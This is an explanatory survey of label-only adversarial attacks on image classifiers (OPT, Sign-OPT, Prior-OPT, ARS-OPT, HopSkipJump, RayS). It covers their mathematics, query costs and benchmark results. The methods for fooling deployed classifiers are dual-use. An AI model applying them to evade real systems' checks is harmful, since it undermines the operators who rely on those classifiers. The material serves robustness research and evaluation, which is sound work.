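# Ray-search adversarial attacks that see only labels: their link to the gradient sign and their query cost in high dimension

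## What a label-only attacker can measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but outputs "bus" after a small change to the pixel values. People often cannot see the change. Researchers build attacks, which are procedures that search for such inputs, partly because they worry about deployed systems and partly because running an attack is the usual way to measure how robust a classifier is.

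In a ray-search attack, the attacker submits an input to the model and sees only the predicted class. Each such exchange is one query. Starting from a clean input (one the model classifies correctly), the attacker picks a direction, measures how far along it the predicted class changes, and then looks for directions in which that distance is shorter. The main questions are whether this search ends up near the direction that an attacker with full access to the model would compute, and how many queries it needs when the input consists of many thousands of numbers.

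### The size of a change and the level of access

An image is a vector x of n numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The dimension n is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images, and 150,528 for the 224 × 224 colour images common in work on the larger ImageNet set. The L2 norm of a change δ to the image is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest absolute entry. An L-infinity bound of ε lets all n values change by up to ε at once, so the permitted images form a cube of side 2ε around x, called the L-infinity ball.

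Moving each of an image's n values by ε produces a change with an L∞ length of ε but an L2 length of ε√n. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) set ε to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, about 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit brightness scale. Moving every value by that much gives an L2 length of about 1.7. At their ImageNet setting of 0.05, the L2 length is over 19.

The set of allowed changes is one part of a threat model, and *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defended classifiers, defines the term by that set alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, has a wider notion that also takes in the attacker's goal and knowledge. The goal may be untargeted (any wrong class will do) or targeted (the model must output one particular wrong class). As for knowledge, there are three levels of access to the model:

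- Gradients. The attacker has the network's weights and can compute how the loss, the error measure used in training, responds to each input value.
- Scores. The attacker receives a probability or similar number for each class.
- Labels. The attacker receives the name of the top class.

Papers call the attacker at the first level "white-box". Beyond that the vocabulary is a mess, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) complained early on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, count both scores and labels as black-box access, while Chen and Gu keep "black-box" for scores and treat labels as a separate category. "Label-only" avoids the problem. (Brendel and colleagues also list transfer attacks, which craft the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one.)

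Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of one spectrum, measured by the number of queries. An attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the classifying function exactly. On this view, more queries can make up for a lack of access, and the interesting quantity is how fast the number of queries needed grows.

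### Why only the boundary is informative

Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 0.90, and a small change to the image lowers it to 0.89. An attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. The usual way to estimate a gradient from a model's outputs is to nudge the input and divide the change in output by the size of the nudge. With only labels, this gives zero almost everywhere. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's objective as a step function, which is flat except for sudden jumps and so has no slope to follow.

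The jumps lie on the decision boundary, the surface where the top class changes. Near the boundary, a tiny change can flip the label, so an attacker can use queries there to tell helpful changes from unhelpful ones. Label-only attacks therefore search only near the boundary. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give this restriction as the main reason the setting is hard.

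Cheng and colleagues found a way to get a smoothly varying number out of labels, in the attack they call OPT. Fix a direction s and walk from x along it until the label changes. The distance walked is the boundary radius:

ρ(s) = the smallest r > 0 at which the label of x + r·s differs from the label of x.

When s is a sign vector, with all n entries +1 or −1, ρ(s) is the change per input value and can be compared directly with ε. The papers mostly rescale the direction to unit L2 length first, which multiplies the radius of a sign vector by √n. A small change in direction usually changes the radius only a little, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attack becomes an ordinary problem of minimising ρ over directions. The model doesn't have to be differentiable. Cheng and colleagues applied the attack to gradient boosted decision trees, which have no gradient to compute.

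If the label never changes along a ray, Xu and colleagues set the radius to infinity. Rays often miss the target class in a targeted attack, because most directions from a picture of a cat do not lead to the region for "bus". *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason that RayS, Chen and Gu's ray search over sign vectors, handles only untargeted attacks. The paper adds that in an untargeted attack any direction works if one goes far enough. This usually holds, but it can fail for real images because their values must stay between 0 and 1.

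### Measuring the radius by binary search

If the label at r = 0 is the original one and the label at r = 1 is different, the boundary lies somewhere between. The attacker queries the midpoint, 0.5. If the label there is still the original, the boundary is further out and 0.5 becomes the new lower end; if the label has changed, 0.5 becomes the new upper end. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries the attacker knows the radius to within 1/1024, about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step. The attack reports the upper end because the label at that point differs from the original.

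This count does not depend directly on the dimension n, but n can enter through the precision that a particular attack requires. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright shrink the tolerance as the image grows, to 1/n² in the L-infinity case, so one search takes 24 queries on CIFAR-10 and 35 on a 224 × 224 image. This growth is only logarithmic in n. If the total number of queries grows sharply in high dimension, the cause is therefore not the measurement of any single radius, but probably the number of directions the attack has to try.

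If the ray crosses the boundary more than once, binary search converges to one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues first step outward in equal small steps until the label changes, then bisect only the last step. Once the attack has a good direction and tries slight variations on it, they start from the previous radius and move outward or inward by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points. The search can still miss a thin region of another class between two steps, so a measured radius is an upper bound on the true one.

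The attacker often does not need the exact radius. To compare a new direction with the current best, it can make one query along the new direction at the current best radius. If the label there has changed, the new radius is no longer than the old. RayS uses this test to discard poor directions, and *Sign-OPT* (2019), a successor to OPT, uses it to get the sign of the radius's slope as the direction changes.

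### What an attacker with the gradient would do

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and its derivation takes a few lines. Let a be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with entries a₁ to aₙ. If the loss is roughly linear near x, a change δ raises it by

a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ.

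The L-infinity bound restricts each δᵢ separately to between −ε and +ε, so one can maximise the sum term by term. The term aᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|aᵢ|, when δᵢ is ε times the sign of aᵢ. The best change is therefore ε times the gradient sign, which is the step FGSM takes, and it raises the loss by ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to show that many invisible changes can add up to a large one in high dimension. If the entries have average size m, the rise is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no single value moves by more than ε. A random sign vector has a much smaller effect because its terms mostly cancel. With entries of equal size, its typical effect is about εm√n. This is smaller than the effect of FGSM by a factor of √n, or roughly 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on a 224 × 224 image. This is consistent with a remark by Brendel and colleagues that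 a line search along a random direction produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than a proper attack does.

The same algebra gives the boundary radius. If the label flips once the loss has risen by some amount c, and the loss is linear, then

ρ(s) = c / (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ),

or infinity if the sum is not positive. Take three input values with a = (3, −1, 0.5) and c = 0.9. Along the gradient sign, (+1, −1, +1), the sum is 4.5 and the radius 0.2. With the last sign wrong the radius is about 0.26. With the first sign wrong the sum is negative and the ray never reaches the boundary. An attacker who can only measure radii could thus find the gradient sign by looking for the sign vector with the smallest radius, and mistakes on the small entries would cost little.

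Every sign vector points from x to a corner of the L-infinity ball. The argument for searching only corners is that a linear function on a cube always reaches its maximum at one. Under an L2 bound, the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, and corners have no special role. Searching only corners leaves 2ⁿ candidate directions instead of a continuum. This restriction has some support beyond the linear case. Chen and Gu cite earlier experiments in which projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and so does not rely on one linear approximation, also ended mostly at corners.

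The derivation is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same step caused errors on 89.4% of the test images for a neural network that classified all ten digits. The researchers concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing exactly where along a line a network stops being linear. The clean image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

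The explanation is therefore doubtful, though the method works. For ray search, this means that the formula for ρ(s) is an approximation, and that it is less accurate along the gradient sign than in other directions. The gradient at the clean image may also differ from the gradient where the ray meets the boundary. FGSM is a modest baseline in any case, since PGD succeeded on every image in the tests on undefended models that Chen and Gu report.

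### Attacks that walk along the boundary

Ma and colleagues distinguish attacks that search for a direction from the clean image, such as OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS, from attacks that start with a large perturbation and shrink it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first of the second kind to work on ImageNet. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the clean image constant, then a small step towards the clean image, and accepts the result only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the sideways step so that about half of these steps stay misclassified, the proportion expected where the boundary looks flat. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, also uses the failed steps. It bisects to a point on the boundary, queries a batch of small random displacements around that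 point (100 at first, more later), and averages them after flipping the sign of those that give the original label. The average points roughly along the gradient. The attack jumps in that direction, or along the sign of the average under the L-infinity norm, halves the jump until the label is wrong, and bisects back towards the clean image.

The two families are closely related, since any point on the boundary defines a ray from the clean image and HopSkipJump ends each round with a binary search along that ray. They differ in what the attack updates, which is a point in one family and a direction in the other. Efficiency varies a great deal within each family. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, although far fewer were enough for a change that people would not notice. After 1,000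 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured a median L2 distance of 0.56 for HopSkipJump, 2.07 for OPT and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

### How researchers score an attack

The main measure is the success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack changes the label within ε and the query budget. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that an attack has failed if it finds nothing valid before the budget runs out. Accuracy under attack is the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, so a model with 80% accuracy that faces a 25% success rate keeps 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60%. This is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed.

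By default, a ray search keeps lowering the radius until it runs out of queries, even after the radius falls below ε. One run therefore yields a curve of success rate against ε, or a median distance at a fixed number of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright present their main results as median distances. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the curve, and for attacks without a bound on the perturbation, it recommends reporting the perturbation's size instead of a success rate.

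Whether the score should include a query budget is debatable. *Obfuscated Gradients* objects to artificial limits on the attacker's computation because a defence that only slows an attack does not make the model more robust. That seems right for computation, but a model's owner can meter queries and charge for them, and a query budget then describes a real constraint.

The average number of queries can mislead because most papers compute it over successful attacks only. Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50 with at most 10,000 queries each. OPT averaged 1,345 queries and Sign-OPT 3,104, but OPT succeeded on 14.2% of the images and Sign-OPT on 36.0%. Chen and Gu point out, about the same pattern in their tests on handwritten digits, that OPT's average covers only "the most vulnerable examples". If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, which still favors the attack that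 fails more often, the averages become about 8,770 for OPT and 7,520 for Sign-OPT, reversing their order. Medians can mislead in the same way. In the same ImageNet experiment, HopSkipJump had a median of 183 queries and RayS 296, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% of the images and RayS on 99.8%.

Success rates also need careful reading when they come from a paper proposing a competing attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump reached a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which puts at least half of their images well within 0.05. Chen and Gu found that it brought fewer than one in five images within 0.05 after 10,000 queries. The test images were different, and the earlier experiment used only 100 of them, but such a wide gap suggests that implementation or settings also played a part.

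## Searching over continuous directions by estimating a gradient

Gradient descent is the usual way to minimise a smoothly varying quantity such as the boundary radius, but the attacker cannot compute the gradient of the radius and has to estimate it from measurements. OPT and Sign-OPT do this with random probes. Their successors add gradients from other models or momentum.

Let the direction θ be any real vector of L2 length 1, so that ρ(θ) is an L2 distance. For the linear loss of the FGSM derivation, ρ(θ) = c/(a·θ), where a is the loss gradient and a·θ = a₁θ₁ + … + aₙθₙ. Tilting the ray in the direction a − (a·θ)θ, the part of a perpendicular to the ray, lowers ρ(θ) fastest. Each descent step turns the ray towards a, and the search stops when the two are parallel.

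*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a differentiable network. The gradient of ρ is proportional to the gradient, with respect to θ, of the model's margin at the point where the ray crosses the boundary. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. These attacks therefore estimate the slope at the boundary, whereas FGSM uses the slope at the clean image.

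These methods also search for a different direction from FGSM's, at least in their usual L2 form. In the earlier example with a = (3, −1, 0.5) and c = 0.9, the ray along a reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.28, and the ray along the gradient sign reaches it at 0.35. A perfect L2 search that started at the gradient sign would therefore move away from it. However, the gradient sign requires a smaller maximum change to any input value, 0.20 compared with 0.26 along a.

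### OPT: a binary search for every probe

One round of OPT, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Start from a direction θ with a measured radius ρ(θ).
2. Draw a random vector u with n independent Gaussian entries and tilt the ray slightly, to θ + βu, with β = 0.005.
3. Measure the radius along the tilted ray by binary search, and compute the slope (ρ(θ + βu) − ρ(θ)) / β.
4. Multiply u by this slope. Repeat for 20 random vectors and average the results.
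5. Move θ against the average, trying several step sizes and keeping one that works.

The slope in the third step is a finite difference, and for small β it is close to g·u, where g is the true gradient of ρ. The fourth step averages vectors of the form (g·u)u, whose i-th entry is the sum of gⱼuⱼuᵢ over all j. Because the entries of u are independent with variance 1, the term with j = i averages to gᵢ and the others average to zero, so the estimate is correct on average.

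The estimate from any single probe is poor, however, because it points along the random vector u, which in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to g. Cheng and colleagues found one-probe estimates very noisy on high-dimensional problems, so they average 20 of them.

If the gradient of ρ changes at a bounded rate, OPT provably needs at most on the order of n/δ² rounds to bring the average squared gradient below δ². For a rougher ρ, the bound becomes n²/δ³. These bounds require smaller β and finer binary searches as n grows, but the finer searches add few queries. When the gradient is small, slight tilts of the ray no longer help much, but the ray may still be far from the best one.

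The third step uses most of the queries. Each binary search takes tens of queries, according to *Sign-OPT*. If it took 15, one gradient estimate from 20 probes would take 300 queries, not counting those used to choose the step size. In their ImageNet test on ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 4.71 for OPT after about 127,000 queries, against 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after 123,000. With around twice as many queries, the distances were 3.11 and 3.77. A white-box attack reached 1.94. OPT improved on random walks along the boundary, but few attackers could make as many queries as it needed.

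### Sign-OPT: one query for every probe

Sign-OPT keeps the random probes but drops the binary search for each one. For each probe u, it uses the one-query comparison from the previous section and records +1 if the radius along the tilted ray θ + βu is longer than the current radius, and −1 if it is shorter. The attack multiplies each probe by its sign, averages the results, and moves θ in the direction opposite the average. It then runs a binary search to measure the radius along the new direction.

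For each probe, Sign-OPT takes the sign of one number, the change in radius, and multiplies a whole random vector by it. The resulting estimate has entries of many sizes, so despite the method's name, it is not a sign vector like the one FGSM uses. *Sign-OPT* also tried taking the sign of every entry, as an earlier score-based method had done, and found that this converged more slowly.

The test compares against a radius measured by binary search, which reports the upper end of its last interval and so can overestimate the true radius. If β is so small that the probe changes the radius by less than this error, the answer will usually be −1 regardless of the probe. The step β must therefore be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough that the change in radius exceeds the search tolerance.

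A variant, SVM-OPT, treats the signs as labels in a classification problem. Each sign shows which side of a plane through the origin the gradient lies on, and a support vector machine finds a vector consistent with all the signs. This makes more careful use of the same queries than averaging does, but the two attacks performed about equally well, so the paper mostly reports results for the simpler one.

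*Sign-OPT* claims 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks in tests on 100 images per dataset. In these tests, HopSkipJump, which appeared at about the same time, was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller changes to the images.

The paper's convergence theorem is less helpful. It assumes a smooth ρ, a bounded gradient and symmetric, single-peaked noise in the estimate. After T rounds of Q probes each, it bounds the expected length of the gradient by a quantity of order

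√n/√T + n/√Q.

Running more rounds shrinks only the first term. To keep the second term fixed, Q must grow with n², which is over nine million for a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers typically use about 200 probes. The theorem doesn't explain why that works, so it is better to look at the estimate itself.

### How the estimate depends on dimension

Let g now be the true gradient of ρ scaled to length 1, and let u₁ to u_q be random unit vectors at right angles to one another. The original Sign-OPT draws these vectors independently, but they are almost at right angles when q is far below n. Write tᵢ for the overlap g·uᵢ. Then tᵢ² averages 1/n, and |tᵢ| averages about √(2/(πn)).

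Sign-OPT forms the vector v = sign(t₁)u₁ + … + sign(t_q)u_q. Multiplying each probe by its own sign makes all the overlaps positive, so v·g = |t₁| + … + |t_q|. As the probes are at right angles, v has length √q. The cosine between v and g is therefore the sum of the |tᵢ| divided by √q, and on average this is about

√q · √(2/(πn)) = √(2q/(πn)).

For q = 200, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and 0.03 on a 224 × 224 image (n = 150,528). The corresponding angles are about 78 and 88 degrees.

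Ma and colleagues derive the exact averages, with Γ for the gamma function:

E[cos] = √q · Γ(n/2) / (Γ((n+1)/2) · √π)

E[cos²] = (1/n) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

Both agree with the approximation. At n = 3,072, the square root of the second expression is 0.204. The proof assumes that ρ is differentiable at θ, that the step is small enough for the change to have the same sign as the slope, and that the model always returns the same output for the same input.

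An attacker who measured every slope exactly could weight each probe by tᵢ itself, which would give a cosine of about √(q/n). Using only the signs multiplies this by √(2/π), a loss of 20%. Sign-OPT therefore needs π/2, or about 1.6, times as many probes to reach the same cosine, but it saves a binary search on each. On a CIFAR-10 image, OPT's 20 probes give a cosine of about 0.08 for the 300 queries assumed above, while Sign-OPT gets 0.20 with 200 queries. The high dimension lowers the cosine far more than discarding the magnitudes does, and it would lower it just as much with exact slopes. Ma and colleagues write that the sign trick significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate, which is too strong a description of a 20% loss.

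For the linear loss one can follow the effect through a whole search. Let φ be the angle between the ray and a. If the attack always picks the best ray in the plane that contains θ and v, each round multiplies sin²φ by one minus the squared cosine, or about 1 − 2q/(πn). After N probe queries in total,

sin²φ ≈ exp(−2N/(πn)).

The number of queries needed to reach a given angle is proportional to n and does not depend on the batch size q. Getting within 45 degrees of the direction a, where the radius is still 1.4 times the minimum, takes about 1.1n queries. That is about 3,300 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 164,000 for a 224 × 224 image.

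The attack improves faster on real networks than this calculation predicts. While N is well below n, the predicted radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so going from 2,000 to 10,000 queries should divide it by 2.2. Ma and colleagues measured Sign-OPT on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and its average L2 distance fell from 21.2 to 4.8 over the same range, a factor of about 4.4. Something that the linear model leaves out, perhaps the curvature of the boundary, speeds up the search. The cosine formula does not assume a linear loss, so each gradient estimate is still as inaccurate as the formula predicts.

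### Borrowing gradients from other models

Random probes carry little information in high dimension, so an attacker can look for better ones. Networks trained on similar images tend to have somewhat similar gradients. Ma and colleagues use this similarity in two attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, which take gradients, called priors, from substitute models that the attacker has full access to. The target model still returns only labels, but this attacker knows more than one without a substitute model.

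To get a prior, the attack runs a binary search along θ to find the substitute model's boundary. It then computes the gradient of the substitute's margin at that point, which is proportional to the gradient of the substitute's boundary radius. These steps use no queries to the target model. In a targeted attack, the ray may reach the target class in one model but not the other. The attack then uses the boundary of another wrong class that the ray reaches in the substitute.

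Prior-Sign-OPT treats the prior as one more probe and asks for its sign with a single query. Suppose there are k priors, already made orthogonal to one another and scaled to length 1, and let αᵢ be the cosine between the i-th prior and the true gradient. Write A for the sum of the αᵢ². With q − k random probes, the expected cosine of the estimate is

E[cos] = (1/√q) · [ |α₁| + … + |α_k| + (q − k) · √(1 − A) · C ],

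where C = Γ((n−k)/2) / (Γ((n−k+1)/2) · √π), again about √(2/(πn)).

Under this formula, even a perfect prior, with α = 1, gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is only 1/√q, or 0.07 for q = 200. This is because the sign test gives the prior the same weight as each of the 199 useless vectors. Ma and colleagues calculate that, on a CIFAR-10 image with q = 200, one prior helps only if its own cosine with the gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.611. Even at the best value in that range, the estimate's expected cosine rises only from 0.204 to 0.215.

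Prior-OPT fixes the weights. It measures the slope along each prior by finite difference, with a binary search, as OPT did for every probe. It combines all the random probes into one vector by the sign method, scales that vector to length 1, and measures the slope along it as well. Adding the k + 1 vectors, each multiplied by its slope, gives the estimate. For this one,

E[cos²] = A + (1 − A) · (2(q − k − 1)/π + 1) / (n − k).

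The first term is the part the priors explain, and the second is what the random probes find in the remainder. The paper gives only upper and lower bounds on E[cos], not an exact formula, but for one prior and q = 200 the bounds are so close together that the square root of E[cos²] can be used instead. The table shows the formulas' values for that case. Without a prior, the values for Sign-OPT are 0.20 and 0.03.

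| Cosine of the prior with the true gradient | Prior-Sign-OPT, n = 3,072 | Prior-OPT, n = 3,072 | Prior-Sign-OPT, n = 150,528 | Prior-OPT, n = 150,528 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

On large images, even a mediocre prior contributes more to the gradient estimate than all the random probes combined. A prior whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.1 more than triples the quality of Prior-OPT's estimate at n = 150,528 but barely improves it at n = 3,072.

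### When the borrowed gradient is poor

If the prior is useless, Prior-OPT's estimate is roughly as good as Sign-OPT's, because Prior-OPT still uses random probes. Ma and colleagues show that, for the same q, its estimate is better than Sign-OPT's when A exceeds about 2k/(πn). For one prior, this threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.014 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002 on a 224 × 224 image, so the prior only has to align with the gradient better than a typical random probe does.

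That comparison leaves out the extra binary searches. One estimate uses q − k queries for the random probes plus k + 1 searches. With q = 200, one prior and 15 queries per search, the total is 229 queries. Sign-OPT could use the additional queries for more probes, so the prior needs a cosine of about 0.08 on the small image and 0.011 on the large one to be worth using. These thresholds are still low, but a prior can fall below them.

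Prior-OPT seems to have failed in one experiment, where the target was a vision transformer (ViT) and the substitute was a ResNet-50, which has a very different architecture. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT was ahead of Sign-OPT, with an average L2 distance of 22.7 against 25.3, but after 10,000 it was behind, at 5.20 against 4.57. The extra searches would leave Prior-OPT with around an eighth fewer rounds, which could account for much of the gap. Prior-OPT reached 3.75 when the substitute was ConViT, a hybrid closer in design to the target.

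The random probes are necessary. Ma and colleagues also tested versions that use only the priors, in targeted attacks on another transformer, GC ViT. With a ResNet-50 prior, the prior-only version of Prior-OPT stopped improving after about 2,000 queries and succeeded on 2.3% of images. Sign-OPT, which uses random probes and no prior, reached 61.2% after 20,000 queries. The full Prior-OPT reached 60.5%, so here the substitute helped early on but not by the end.

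### What Prior-OPT achieved

The main experiments used 1,000 correctly classified images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and compared the new attacks with 11 others. The eight ImageNet target models included both convolutional networks and transformers. Untargeted attacks could use 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 20,000. An ImageNet attack counted as successful if the L2 distance was below √(0.001n), where n is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 image, this threshold is 12.3, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 per input value.

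On ResNet-101, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, Ma and colleagues report an average distance of 2.16 for Prior-OPT, 4.75 for Sign-OPT and 5.16 for HopSkipJump. This pairing favors Prior-OPT because the two networks belong to the same family. On the Swin Transformer, a harder target, one ResNet-50 prior reduced the distance only from 9.90 to 9.63 and slightly lowered the success rate, from 74.7% to 73.0%. Adding ConViT reduced the distance to 4.90 and raised the success rate to 94.5%, and using five substitutes gave a distance of 2.58.

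The most convincing test is on CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs from the internet and so differs from all the ImageNet substitutes. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, while Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% with one ResNet-50 prior and on 89.8% with five priors.

The starting direction alone can account for much of the early gain. If the attacker runs PGD on the substitute and uses the resulting direction as the initial θ, Prior-OPT's distance on ResNet-101 after 1,000 queries is 4.9 instead of 18.4.

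In targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with two substitutes, Prior-Sign-OPT reached a distance of 10.8 after 20,000 queries and Prior-OPT reached 18.0, although the cosine formulas rank Prior-OPT higher. Ma and colleagues observe that Prior-OPT leads in targeted attacks below 5,000 queries and that Prior-Sign-OPT does better later. The expected accuracy of a single estimate is evidently not enough to predict how a long search ends.

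### Adding momentum

All these attacks use their gradient estimates in plain gradient descent. Xu and colleagues, in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, keep the same probes but replace plain descent with ARS-OPT. This method adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which also uses the directions of earlier steps to choose the next one.

The attack keeps two vectors, the current direction θ and a momentum vector m, which start out equal. In each round it first forms a look-ahead direction, a weighted average of the two:

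θ′ = (1 − w)θ + w·m.

It then estimates the gradient at θ′ instead of at θ. The sign method with q random probes gives a vector v of length 1, and a finite difference along v gives the slope. Multiplying v by its slope produces a first estimate, g₁, the projection of the true gradient onto v. On average g₁ points the right way but is too short, by the factor

κ = (1/n) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1),

the mean squared cosine from before. Dividing by κ gives a second estimate, g₂, which has the right length on average. At q = 200 this means multiplying by 24 on a CIFAR-10 image and by almost 1,200 on a 224 × 224 one, so g₂ is extremely noisy.

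The short estimate updates the direction and the long one updates the momentum:

θ_new = θ′ − g₁/L and m_new = m − (ζ/w)·g₂.

Here L is an upper estimate of how fast the gradient of ρ can change, and ζ = κ²/L is small enough to limit the noise. The weight w is the positive solution of w² = ζγ(1 − w), and the attack multiplies γ by 1 − w after every round. PARS-OPT adds priors to this method in the same way as Prior-OPT.

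Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the radius after T rounds and the best possible radius shrinks as 1/T² for ARS-OPT, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The dimension n affects the bound through ζ. For ARS-OPT, the bound on the gap is of order L/(κT)², and κT is about 2N/(πn), where N = qT is the total number of probe queries. The same quantity governed the search under a linear loss. Acceleration reduces the number of queries needed for high precision, but doubling n still doubles the number that the bound requires.

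A good prior can change this, because ζ then depends mainly on the share of the gradient's squared length that the priors capture. According to the paper's formula, a prior that captures a tenth of it (a cosine of 0.32 with the gradient) reduces the rounds needed on a 224 × 224 image by a factor of about 11.

The theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that ρ is smooth and convex. However, ρ is not convex even for a linear classifier. With two input values and a boundary one unit away along the first axis, ρ(θ) = √(θ₁² + θ₂²)/θ₁ for a θ of any length. The radius is 1 at (0.5, 0) and 1.67 at (1.5, 2), which average 1.33. At the midpoint, (1, 1), it is 1.41, but a convex function can't exceed the average there. Convexity fails because ρ does not depend on the length of θ, and a smooth function with that property is not convex anywhere its slope is nonzero. Fixing θ₁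 = 1 restores convexity in this example, so the theorem may still describe part of what happens near a good direction, but it does not guarantee that an attack on a real network will behave the same way.

The evidence for momentum is thus mainly experimental. Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer and compared their attacks with 13 others. The table gives average L2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The attacks with priors used two substitute models.

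| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, probes from a subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |

Momentum helped a lot in targeted attacks, which have larger budgets and longer searches. In untargeted attacks, it helped on Swin but hurt slightly on Inception-v4. ARS-OPT also replaces Sign-OPT's search for a step size with the fixed step 1/L, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of momentum. On CLIP, the success rate was 19.4% for Sign-OPT and 30.7% for ARS-OPT. With the same two substitutes, Prior-OPT reached 73.4% and PARS-OPT reached 78.8%.

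In three of the four columns, the change from ARS-OPT to its subspace version is larger than the change from Sign-OPT to ARS-OPT. The subspace version draws its probes from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, while Inception-v4 takes 299 × 299 images, with n = 268,203. By the cosine formula, 200 probes give a cosine of 0.02 in the full space and 0.12 in the subspace. The 0.12 is the cosine with the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, so the method works only if a sizable part of the gradient lies there, and the measurements suggest that it does. Xu and colleagues did not run Sign-OPT in the same subspace, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the lower dimension alone. QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that also draws its probes from a subspace but has no momentum, reached 3.66 on Inception-v4 in the untargeted test, slightly better than ARS-OPT's 3.92.

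## Searching over sign vectors: the RayS algorithm

OPT and Sign-OPT use most of their queries to estimate a slope, and in high dimension their estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true slope. RayS, which Chen and Gu presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2020, searches without estimating a slope. It stores one sign vector, flips some of its signs, and keeps the change if the boundary radius gets shorter.

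### Why only sign vectors

No finite number of queries can cover a continuum of directions, so Chen and Gu wanted a finite list that the attack could test directly. They chose the directions that point to the corners of the L-infinity ball, because FGSM's step ends at a corner and PGD's usually does too. The idea came from *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019), which searches the corners using the model's scores. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), that attack starts from the same linear approximation as FGSM and uses local search to choose which input values to raise by ε and which to lower.

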